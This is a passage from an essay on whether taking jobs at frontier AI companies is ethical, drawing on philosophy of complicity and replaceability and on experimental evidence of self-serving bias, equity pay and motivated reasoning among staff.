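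Williams's argument also applies only to commitments a person really has. George opposes weapons research itself. A researcher committed to preventing an AI catastrophe may be acting on that commitment by joining the company. The argument applies more directly to people who think nobody should be building these systems.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He rejects the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", because a fair description of the weapons scientist's choice must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise accept. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if one did.

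He thinks it is more promising to look for consequences the scientist has left out. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the replacement might not have cared about doing. Refusing on principle also makes the field slightly less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts and then secretly works as slowly as possible has to deceive colleagues every day, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of their life.

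These effects don't always settle the matter. Glover concedes that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job. He distrusts the alternative principle, which he names after the novelist Solzhenitsyn, that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He thinks our admiration for people who live by that principle makes us too quick to conclude that they chose rightly.

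Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's essay, raises the worry that people would abuse his view by using specious arguments about making no difference to excuse terrible behaviour. One of Glover's answers is that a consistent morality might require people to keep parts of it secret. That answer is little help in AI safety, because people in the field argue about their jobs on public forums.

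### Harms too small to notice

Another excuse is that the job does some harm, but too little to matter. Glover answers with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate. They begin to feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, although no single bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes has done a fraction of it.

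Speeding up AI is a harm of this kind. In the worked case, an average employee brings powerful AI forward by about 17 minutes, but 5,000 of them bring it forward by 60 days. An employee's average effect can be the same even if progress comes in jumps and most employees' work doesn't change the date of any release. Kagan (2011) argues that when many people's acts together do harm, but no single act seems to matter, each act has some chance of triggering the harm. A one-in-5,000 chance of bringing AI forward by 60 days also comes to about 17 minutes on average.

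Derek Parfit makes a similar point about small probabilities in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A nuclear engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. This reasoning also applies to a microdoom.

Parfit then imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause severe pain. Each may act wrongly because the tiny amounts of pain he adds to a thousand people sum to a lot, or because he knowingly belongs to a group that causes the suffering, even if he makes nobody's pain worse by himself. Parfit prefers the first explanation but thinks the second is less controversial.

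The appeal to the group matters for employees who are easy to replace, because it can apply even if none of them individually makes a difference. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither changed the outcome. Parfit says both acted wrongly because they killed him together. But he doesn't condemn everyone who takes part in a death that would have happened anyway. Suppose X has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, since X is the real murderer and Y would have acted differently if X hadn't poisoned the man.

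A researcher who takes a harmful job because others would do worse is claiming to be like Y. She can test this by asking whether she would stop if every other developer did. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, but he warns that people can also say this because they want to be involved. Even an honest researcher isn't quite in Y's position, because the poisoned man is certain to die, whereas an AI catastrophe is not certain and joining the race can make one more likely.

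### What makes someone complicit

To be complicit is to share responsibility for a wrong that you help other people commit. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally do their part in what a group does are accountable for the result, whatever difference their part made, so being replaceable is no defence. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the absence of any one crew would hardly have mattered.

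Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), put more weight on what a person contributes. She is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows, or should know, that she is helping with a wrong, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's aim. Her blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly she acted, how much she contributed, and whether she shared the aim. A contribution counts for more when it is close to the wrong and hard to do without, so being replaceable can reduce her blame without removing it. They also think complicity can be justified on balance. For example, aid workers may be right to keep feeding refugees even though a militia takes some of the food.

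Katz applies their account to shoppers and argues that a purchase can contribute to a wrong even when so many others buy the product that one sale makes no difference. Katz finds it hard to see shopping as joining in a group's action. An employee can't claim not to be joining in, because they have agreed to help with what the company does.

An employee is complicit only if the company is doing something wrong, and its net effect on risk doesn't determine whether it is. A company could leave the world safer than it would otherwise be and still wrong people by endangering them without their consent. Carlsmith, for example, defends Anthropic's overall effect but doesn't believe any private firm should be able to endanger everyone alive in this way.

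### Three posts at the same company

**The safety researcher** has the strongest case. In the worked example, her research removes 4.4 microdooms and her speed-up adds 1.2. The speed-up is a side effect, since her plan would succeed just as well if the company never made money from her findings. If she would be glad if those findings delayed a release, she doesn't share the aim of building the model quickly. She also endangers the same people she protects, as a surgeon does when using a risky anaesthetic to treat something worse. Unlike the surgeon, she can't ask everyone's permission, because there are eight billion of them, but each has a reason to accept a trade that leaves them safer. Her case is weaker if she mostly works on whatever the product team wants.

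**The capabilities researcher** who intends to be a moderating presence is the closest to George. Suppose she is the careful engineer from the earlier example, who would do 4 units of harm in a job where the next candidate would do 8. She has to make models more capable to keep her job, so the harmful work is her means of gaining influence. Her work is also close to the harm, and if she is very good at it, the company will find her hard to replace. Her benefit depends entirely on how she compares with the next candidate. If that candidate would have been more careful than she supposes, or if the company hires them both, she has only done harm.

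George would at least moderate the research by being less zealous, but a frontier company is unlikely to tolerate that for long. Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, made them inefficient on purpose and saved 1,200 of his Jewish workers. The capabilities researcher, by contrast, would produce better models. To justify that, she should be able to name something she would do that the next candidate wouldn't, such as refusing to use a training method on the largest model before testing it. She should also have good evidence that managers would listen.

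**The accountant** is far from the harm and very easy to replace. Parfit defines the group that together causes a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, though he admits there isn't always a single smallest group. If a few hundred researchers could have stopped a dangerous model by leaving, the accountant may not belong to the group. Kutz would probably include her, because she intentionally helps to run the company. Unlike the safety researcher, she does nothing at work to reduce the risk.

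She might try to make up for her part with donations. On the earlier guesses, giving away $50,000 a year for three years averts about 1.1 microdooms, slightly less than the 1.2 in an average employee's share of the speed-up. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that the company would otherwise hire an equally good accountant, she adds only 0.12 microdooms, and her donations avert about nine times that. Parfit would use the smaller figure for the harm. Someone who agrees with Kutz would say that she still took part in something wrong, even if she donates.

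### Positions on AI jobs

The default advice in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* is to avoid any career that directly causes significant harm, even if it seems to do more good overall. Such a job may violate people's rights. It can also damage your character and reputation, and encourage others to take similar jobs without your good intentions. People tend to overestimate the benefits, and there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good. Moral uncertainty is another reason for caution. Only 24 per cent of 931 philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so it would be rash to assume that only consequences matter.

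80,000 Hours allows exceptions when the benefits are about 100 times the harms, though it thinks people could reasonably set the threshold anywhere from 10 to 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times as large may be enough. When the ratio is below 100, 80,000 Hours also suggests asking whether the harm is a means to the good result, whether the people harmed consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

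The safety researcher's benefits are 3.7 times her harms, which is enough if the harm is a side effect. Under a strict reading she should still refuse, because nobody outside the company has consented to the danger. That seems too harsh, since the rules fit cases where some people suffer so that others can benefit, like killing one patient to give his organs to five others, and her work lowers the risk for everyone. The rules are more convincing for the capabilities researcher, who does 4 units of harm to prevent an expected 7.2, a ratio of only 1.8. The thresholds are also only a rough impression of what philosophers think. The advice is most useful as a default that a slightly favourable estimate can't overturn. In its guide to AI companies, 80,000 Hours adds that there is a strong common-sense case for not doing work you believe is harmful, even if it would get done anyway.

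Some people go further and think it is never right to speed up AI progress before there is a plan to make it safe. If everyone followed this rule, the race would end, and nobody would have to guess who might replace them. The rule is also harder to bend in your own favour than an estimate. But it is hard to say which work it forbids. RLHF, for example, was safety research, and it helped to produce ChatGPT. Glover has the same complaint about absolute prohibitions in general, that the list of them grows very long and nobody can say what belongs on it.

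Another objection is that restraint achieves little if others carry on. Carlsmith says this about Anthropic shutting down on its own, and Glover says it about a country that disarms alone and may be destroyed as a result. The objection has less force for individuals, because an engineer who declines a job offer doesn't leave anyone defenceless.

Carlsmith is more permissive, and defends safety researchers even at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic. He accepts that a job with good consequences might still be wrong for other reasons, but has a fairly strong intuition that these researchers' jobs are not wrong. If he is right about even one of them, a harmful employer doesn't make every job there wrong. This is a good argument against a blanket rule, but it doesn't help you decide whether your own job is an exception. His intuitions may also reflect the good character of people he knows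 more than the merits of their jobs.

The last position is that taking such a job usually breaks no moral rule, because the people who take it don't think it does the harm that critics see. The Anthropic capabilities researcher who saw a 25 per cent chance of a horrible mistake argued this in an online discussion. A critic replied that if you work hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud, you owe something to the customers it robbed, even if you didn't know. The researcher conceded that negligence or wilful ignorance could be a fair charge, but thought most people would fail in the same way.

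This is a good argument against calling AI researchers evil, but a poor defence of the work. As Glover points out, judging an action is different from judging the person who does it. A sincere belief formed with reasonable care can reduce someone's blame, but it doesn't make the work less dangerous. Few people at frontier companies can claim never to have heard of the danger, since their own chief executives warn about it in public. Someone who puts the chance of immense harm at one in four knows they are gambling with other people's lives, and has to justify the gamble.

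## How self-interest biases such estimates: the experimental evidence

Anyone who estimates the effect of their own job has a stake in the answer, and so do most of the people who might check it. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people make judgements when they have a stake in the result. None of the main experiments involved AI jobs, and many of the participants were students, but some tested situations similar to deciding whether to stay at a frontier AI company.

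### People need a case for what they want to believe

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion also want to feel objective about it. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But they search for evidence in a biased way. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

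In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article linking caffeine to a disease that affects women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among the men, who were not at risk, coffee drinking made no such difference.

If people need a case for what they want to believe, they have most freedom to believe it when a case is easy to build. An engineer can't persuade herself for long that a program works when it keeps crashing. She can much more easily be wrong about whether her career raises or lowers catastrophic risk, because she will never observe the answer. Serious people disagree about most of the steps in the estimate, such as whether rivals copy good practice and whether an early speed-up does any harm. She can also choose what to compare herself with and adjust many inputs. If she multiplies five inputs together and makes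 each one 20 per cent more favourable to herself, the result is about 2.5 times as large, though nobody could call any single figure unreasonable.

How she would like to adjust her estimates depends on her job. A safety researcher would rather be hard to replace, because she then keeps the credit for her work, while a capabilities researcher would rather be easy to replace, because most of the harm would then have happened without her. Yet both may work at the same company and have been hired from the same pool of applicants.

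### One case file, two sides

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues had pairs of students read the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what the judge would award, with a small bonus for getting close. The pair then tried to settle, knowing that legal costs would reduce their money if they failed.

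*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) summarises the results. When students knew their side before they read the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle. So most of the bias came from how the students read the evidence. Someone who first studies the arguments about AI companies after joining one is in the same position as the students who knew their side before reading.

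The same article describes wage talks in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards both argued from salaries in comparable districts but disagreed about which districts were comparable. Average salaries in the unions' districts were about 2.4 per cent higher than in the boards', at a time when annual pay rises were below 5 per cent. Nobody had to misreport a salary to produce this gap, because each side could choose its own comparisons. An AI researcher can likewise choose whether to compare herself with an empty post, a reckless replacement or her best other job.

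Professional duty doesn't remove this bias. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked people to value a company while playing its buyer, its seller or an auditor for one of them. The auditors first gave a public valuation, then a private one, for which they were paid more the closer they came to the view of impartial experts. Both valuations leaned towards the client, which suggests that the auditors believed what they had said in public. In an earlier account of this research, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported a 30 per cent gap between the two sides' private valuations. They also gave ambiguous accounts to 139 professional auditors, who were more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined working for the company.

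In both experiments, people played a role for about an hour. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested people who argue seriously and often. They went to four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team a side and give it 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, 473 debaters from 58 countries answered questions about their motion, which was one of 19 used in the study. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, they estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win in most of the other rooms, and divided money between two charities, one of which had a position on the motion.

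After 15 minutes, debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their side, and more confident that their side had the better case. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average). There was only weak evidence that their donations shifted. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't noticeably reduce the gap, even though the debaters could then list more of their opponents' arguments. Experienced debaters shifted less on the facts but just as much in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference.

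Part of the reason was that debaters had spent their time thinking up arguments for one side and didn't allow for that when judging which side was stronger. This can happen even to someone with no particular wish to be right. An employee who regularly explains to friends and job candidates why her company is good for the world also collects arguments mostly for one side. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher, so an employer that wants persuasive staff may end up rewarding those who have convinced themselves that its work is good.

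A bias of a quarter of a standard deviation would be enough to change the choice in the worked case. If opinions about the researcher's safety gain and her speed-up vary as widely as the tenfold ranges used there, a shift of that size changes each figure by a factor of about 1.4. If both shifts favour the company job, her direct effect rises from 3.2 microdooms to 5.4. With her other inputs unchanged, her impact compared with the nonprofit job goes from −0.2 to +0.4. The average effect in laboratory studies is almost five times as large as the one Schwardmann and colleagues found. A bias as large as the laboratory average would change each figure about fivefold.

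### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Economists have also tested the replacement excuse directly. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. Others decided in groups of eight with eight mice, and if even one person took the money, all eight mice would die. In the groups 58.6 per cent took it. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

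The difference could be a fluke, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 4 times in 100. But Falk and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, where people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When people in that experiment decided one after another, almost nobody donated after hearing that someone had already made the selfish choice. An engineer who hears that a rival has already released a dangerous feature is in a similar position.

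Someone who cares only about consequences can reasonably take the money when she is in a group. If she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that her choice decides whether the mice live, she should take the €10 unless the deaths would trouble her more than four times as much as the money pleases her. At a 10 per cent chance, the threshold is ten times as much. People are biased if they underestimate the chance that their choice is decisive.

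Participants greatly overestimated their own influence, even though underestimating it would have given them a better excuse for taking the money. Since 58.6 per cent took the money, the chance that seven other people would all refuse it was about 0.2 per cent, but half of the participants put it at 10 per cent or more. In the charity version, spectators with no money at stake made predictions very similar to those of the participants. People do act on the replacement excuse, but this experiment provides no evidence that they deceive themselves about the facts behind it.

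It does show that a true excuse can make the outcome worse. When people decided alone, 46 per cent of the mice died, but in the groups every mouse died because at least one person in each group took the money. Similarly, engineers at several companies will all carry on if each correctly believes that the others will.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that people didn't use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" where a social norm already classed the selfish action as immoral. Where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. AI capabilities work looks more like the second case, because many people in the industry think it admirable and the safety experts whom 80,000 Hours surveyed disagreed about whether to avoid it. People who are unsure about the work are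 probably more tempted by the excuse than people who already think it plainly wrong.

### Sponsors and gifts in medicine

Medicine offers better evidence about real careers, because researchers can compare studies with different funders and match doctors' prescriptions to the gifts they receive. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a Cochrane review (Lundh et al., 2017), combined 75 papers comparing studies by funder. Studies paid for by the maker of a drug or device reported favourable results 27 per cent more often than other studies, and drew favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often.

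The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard quality checks, such as how they assigned patients to groups. So the bias probably came from earlier choices, like which rival drug to test against and at what dose. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that the sponsor's own drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of them. Safety research at an AI company could likewise be competent throughout and still favour the company, if the company decides which questions its staff study and which results they publish.

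Small gifts are also associated with changes in behaviour. DeJong and colleagues (2016) studied nearly 280,000 American doctors and the meals that drug companies bought them, worth under $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted even one meal prescribed the promoted drug more often than those who hadn't, but companies may have bought meals for doctors who already favoured their drugs. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) addressed this by following the same doctors over time. Doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months after its maker bought them something, with no sign of a rise beforehand. They also moved to slightly less effective drugs, but the difference was too small to matter much to patients. Once a patent had expired, they switched to cheap generic versions as quickly as other doctors did.

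This evidence suggests that money shifts judgement even among trained people with a duty to others, and most easily when the options are close. Nobody knows how the effect grows with the sum, so we can't conclude that an employee with valuable shares will be thousands of times more biased than a doctor who accepts a sandwich.

### Other people's bias is easier to see

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) asked trainee doctors at an American university about gifts from drug companies. They found that 61 per cent believed the companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent believed the same of other doctors.

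Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this pattern in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In one experiment, Stanford students rated themselves on good and bad qualities, and most put themselves above average. The psychologists then explained that people tend to rate themselves too favourably, and asked whether the students' own ratings were accurate. About 63 per cent said they were, and 13 per cent said they had been too modest.

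Part of the explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour and themselves by looking inwards. Motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, so someone who checks her own mind for bias finds only arguments for her view. Intelligence doesn't seem to help. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who did better on tests of thinking ability had, if anything, a larger bias blind spot. So when an AI researcher reports that she has examined her motives and found them sound, her report is very little evidence that they are.

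### Objections and failed replications

The main objection to this literature is that people may disagree because they started with different beliefs, rather than because they want a particular conclusion. Kunda described a version of this objection from the 1970s, when critics showed that it could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies it to research on politics. In a typical experiment, people on the left and the right see the same study, and each group trusts it more when it suits their side. But the two groups already held different beliefs about the facts, and it is reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts what you have good grounds to believe, because surprising results are more often wrong.

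The same applies to AI. Suppose an outside evaluator publishes a reassuring report about Anthropic, and an Anthropic engineer finds it convincing while a campaigner dismisses it. Each may think the other is biased, but both may be reasoning well from what they know if the engineer has seen years of careful work and the campaigner has followed a series of weakened promises.

The objection is much stronger against comparisons between people who chose their side, including every comparison between staff at AI companies and their critics, than against studies that assigned sides. Experimenters or organisers assigned the sides of Babcock's litigants, Moore's auditors and the debaters, so the two groups began with the same beliefs on average. Those studies show that taking a side changes what people believe, though it may do so partly through the arguments they rehearse.

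In three later experiments, published as *Rethinking the Link between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand took people's earlier factual beliefs into account and still found that political identity affected how people judged evidence. Earlier researchers had reported that cleverer people were more biased by their identity, but these experiments showed no sign of that. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) likewise found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. So there is now less support for the popular claim that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves.

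Attempts to replicate other results have had mixed success. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the blind-spot experiments with 969 people in total, and again found that people thought themselves less biased than others. Cognitive dissonance theory, a classic explanation of why people defend their own work, did worse. According to the theory, people who freely choose to act against their beliefs will change those beliefs to remove the discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, by getting people to write essays against their own views. Those who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than those who didn't. But both groups moved towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. This fits the finding that debaters came to believe a side they hadn't chosen.

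The debating study is probably the best guide to how large the bias is. The debate organisers assigned sides at random, the economists announced their analysis in advance, and the debaters were skilled people in a setting they cared about. The economists suggest that laboratory studies found larger effects partly because they used unusually divisive issues, and partly because journals prefer striking results. But a debater argues one side for an hour, while an employee may do so for years, and nobody has measured whether the effect grows or fades over that time.

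### What is known about AI staff

The evidence about people in AI consists mainly of personal accounts and one large survey. Bengio writes that for years he told himself any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He was a professor who loved his research and feared that his life's work could do harm, so a company salary can't have been the main motive. He changed his mind when ChatGPT showed how far the technology had come. Kunda's theory predicts this, because the new evidence had made his old view much harder to justify.

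Zarkesh describes a different pressure on people who see themselves as altruistic, whom he thinks Anthropic selects for. He thinks they find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. As he came to think better of Anthropic's competitors, he felt worse about what he had done. His colleagues were well-meaning and very intelligent, but they shared many of his biases, which made those biases harder to notice. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was asking job candidates a blunt question about money, because Amodei worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. If Zarkesh is right, hiring people who don't care about money could remove one source of bias and strengthen another.

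Another account suggests that people sometimes decide before they have estimated anything. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov recalls having an offer from Anthropic in 2022 while leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI. In a friendly talk after lunch, he told a co-founder of Anthropic that the government wouldn't act on AI until it was far too late. The co-founder answered that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join. He could hardly have checked the claim, and it had little to do with what he would add. He warns that he is relying on memory and that emotionally intense moments are easier to remember.

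These accounts show that motivated reasoning happens among AI researchers, but not how common it is. People who look hard at their motives and decide their work is fine have less reason to publish an essay about it. Someone who has changed sides may also find it easier to call their old view biased than to admit that it was reasonable and that they are still unsure.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey on a different subject, people's expectations of AI progress. It compares answers to similar questions from Anthropic's staff and American adults. Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. A Korean summary,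 *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

The gap has at least three possible explanations. Staff may want to believe that their work is momentous and their shares will be valuable. People who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to apply. Or staff may know more about AI. The last explanation has some support. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Someone who sees this every day has good reason to expect more from AI than someone who uses a chatbot only occasionally. Sacher and colleagues favour a similar explanation, partly because staff and the public drew almost the same connection between AI doing more of their own job and higher unemployment. But they work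 with or for the company whose staff they studied, so they also have a stake.

Differences between the two halves of the survey also make the gap harder to interpret. The public sample came from an online panel, which the researchers weighted to match the population. The staff sample was an unweighted internal poll of 1,334 people. Staff could only skip a question, whereas members of the public could answer "don't know". Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. These differences could account for a few points, but hardly for a gap of 52.

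The gap isn't unique to Anthropic. Pew Research Center surveys found AI experts far more optimistic about the technology than the public (Eileen Yam of Pew, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, September 2025). That doesn't settle the matter either, since experts at other companies and universities also have careers in AI.

More importantly, the Anthropic survey covered AI's abilities and economic effects, not whether Anthropic makes a catastrophe more likely. Staff who wanted to believe their work was harmless might prefer to expect less of AI, because less capable AI could do less damage. So even if someone could rule out selection and better information as explanations for the staff's answers, the survey would be poor evidence of bias about whether their work raises or lowers the risk.

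### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would follow job applicants. Before anyone knew who had an offer, researchers would ask every finalist whether the company raises or lowers catastrophic risk, how much a day's delay is worth, and how soon someone else would fill a safety post there, or a capabilities post. They would ask again a year later. Applicants who narrowly got a job should be similar at the start to those who narrowly missed one. If only those who got the job came to think better of the company, selection couldn't explain the difference.

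Detecting a shift as large as the debaters' would take about 250 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers used the first answers as a baseline. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so a large company could find enough people within a year or two.

New staff would also learn things that rejected applicants couldn't, so the researchers would need to separate learning from bias. One way is to have both groups make forecasts that can be checked later, such as whether the company will delay a release or a rival will copy its new policy. Better information should make staff more accurate than rejected applicants, while bias should make their mistakes favour the company more often than not.

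Researchers could also give staff at two companies the same description of a safety decision and choose at random which company's name appears on it. If staff rated the decision higher when it carried their own employer's name, the facts in the description couldn't explain the difference. Tappin's objection would still partly apply, because staff may have good reasons to trust their employer on details the description leaves out. Comparing colleagues who have the same access to information but very different shareholdings would help address this objection. No frontier AI company, including Anthropic, seems to have published a study like this.

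### The critics have stakes too

People outside the companies also have incomes, reputations and past decisions to defend. Bengio, for example, is recruiting for LawZero. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Its benchmarks would presumably be in less demand if people trusted the companies to set their own.

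| Person | What they may want to believe | What they stand to lose if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a frontier company | Her work does more good than its speed-up does harm | Her job, and pride in years of work |
| Capabilities researcher there | Someone else would do the same work | The same, and a clear conscience |
| Former employee who resigned in public | Staying would have been wrong | The point of a costly sacrifice, and a reputation as someone who warned early |
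| Researcher at a safety nonprofit | The danger is large and outside work is the best answer to it | Donors' interest, and the reason for accepting lower pay |
| Outside evaluator inside a company | Access to the company makes a real difference | The access, if a report is too harsh |

These pressures don't all bias people in the same direction. A nonprofit researcher with valuable skills could probably earn much more at a frontier company, so she has a financial reason to decide that such jobs are fine. If she still thinks they are harmful, money probably isn't biasing her, though loyalty to her friends and to her past choices may be. An evaluator gains attention by finding something alarming but may lose access by publishing it.

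Someone who resigns also gains an interest in having been right to leave. Jacob Coxon's warning was more believable because he gave up his shares, but by November he was speaking at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, and it would now be awkward for him to conclude that the company lowers the risk. For that reason, his original judgement deserves more weight than his later ones, unless he has since learned something new.

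The companies' staff probably have more money at stake than their critics do. But Bengio and Zarkesh were both protecting their view of themselves as people who do good, and a campaigner can do that as easily as an engineer. None of the experiments shows that one side of the AI dispute is less prone to bias than the other.

### What a motive does to an argument

Someone's motive for making a claim affects how much to trust it. Suppose an employee at a frontier company would call her job net positive 95 per cent of the time if it was, and 80 per cent of the time if it wasn't. A listener who began at even odds should move only to 54 per cent after hearing her say so. If an expert with no stake in the answer would say it 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent when it was false, the listener should move to 80 per cent. The employee's motive makes her statement very weak evidence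 that the job is net positive, but it doesn't make the statement evidence that the job is harmful.

On the same figures, the employee would call her job harmful 20 per cent of the time if it was harmful and 5 per cent of the time if it wasn't. If she does call it harmful, the listener should now think it 80 per cent likely that she is right. This is why Evan Hubinger's and Samuel Marks's support for Coxon from inside Anthropic counted for so much. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, as with Zarkesh's praise for the company's training delay.

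Readers can check an argument themselves, so they don't have to take the word of the person making it. Carlsmith's case for Anthropic depends partly on whether rivals copy its safety practices, and anyone can look at what the rivals did. Owning shares doesn't affect whether the claim is true, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason, though readers who would like it to be false may be tempted to.

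Knowing a person's motive can still help readers find where an argument may have gone wrong. The experiments suggest checking first what the person used as a comparison and which considerations they left out, since people can bias both without stating anything false. If the reasoning survives that check, the motive no longer matters. But some arguments rest on evidence that outsiders can't see, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. In those cases, readers have to rely on people who have seen the evidence, and should allow for what those people stand to gain.

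## Pay, contracts and colleagues, and how to guard against their influence

People can often weaken the causes of a bias they don't notice, even though they can't argue themselves out of it. Staff at AI companies are under pressure from their pay, contracts and colleagues, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

### Pay and shares

Frontier companies give employees much of their pay in shares, so an employee's wealth depends on the company's success. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its staff's options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides this among roughly 5,300 employees, for an average of $43.9 million each. Most of them probably have less, because the total is before tax and the cost of exercising options, and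 because early hires hold far more than recent ones. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the holdings of at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more each.

New shares vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set time. At Anthropic, nothing vests in the first six months, according to Axios. OpenAI dropped a similar waiting period in December 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, which put OpenAI's share-based pay that year at about $1.5 million per employee. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Alphabet's share price depends much less on any one AI model.

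Before the listing, Anthropic's staff could sell shares only when the company arranged it. In the first such sale, in 2025, people with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each (Maginative, *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*). The company's valuation has since risen about 24-fold, so anyone who sold then to reduce a conflict of interest gave up a large gain. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing, probably until 2027, so its staff still depend on company-arranged sales.

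The listing will eventually make shares easy to sell, but for now it makes them harder to sell. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that most holders must wait up to 180 days, and that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Meanwhile, they can watch the price every day. On the second day of trading it fell from $97.17 to $88.91, which took about $4.4 million off the average employee's holding. An employee who argues for delaying a model can now guess what the delay would cost her and check that guess against the share price the next morning.

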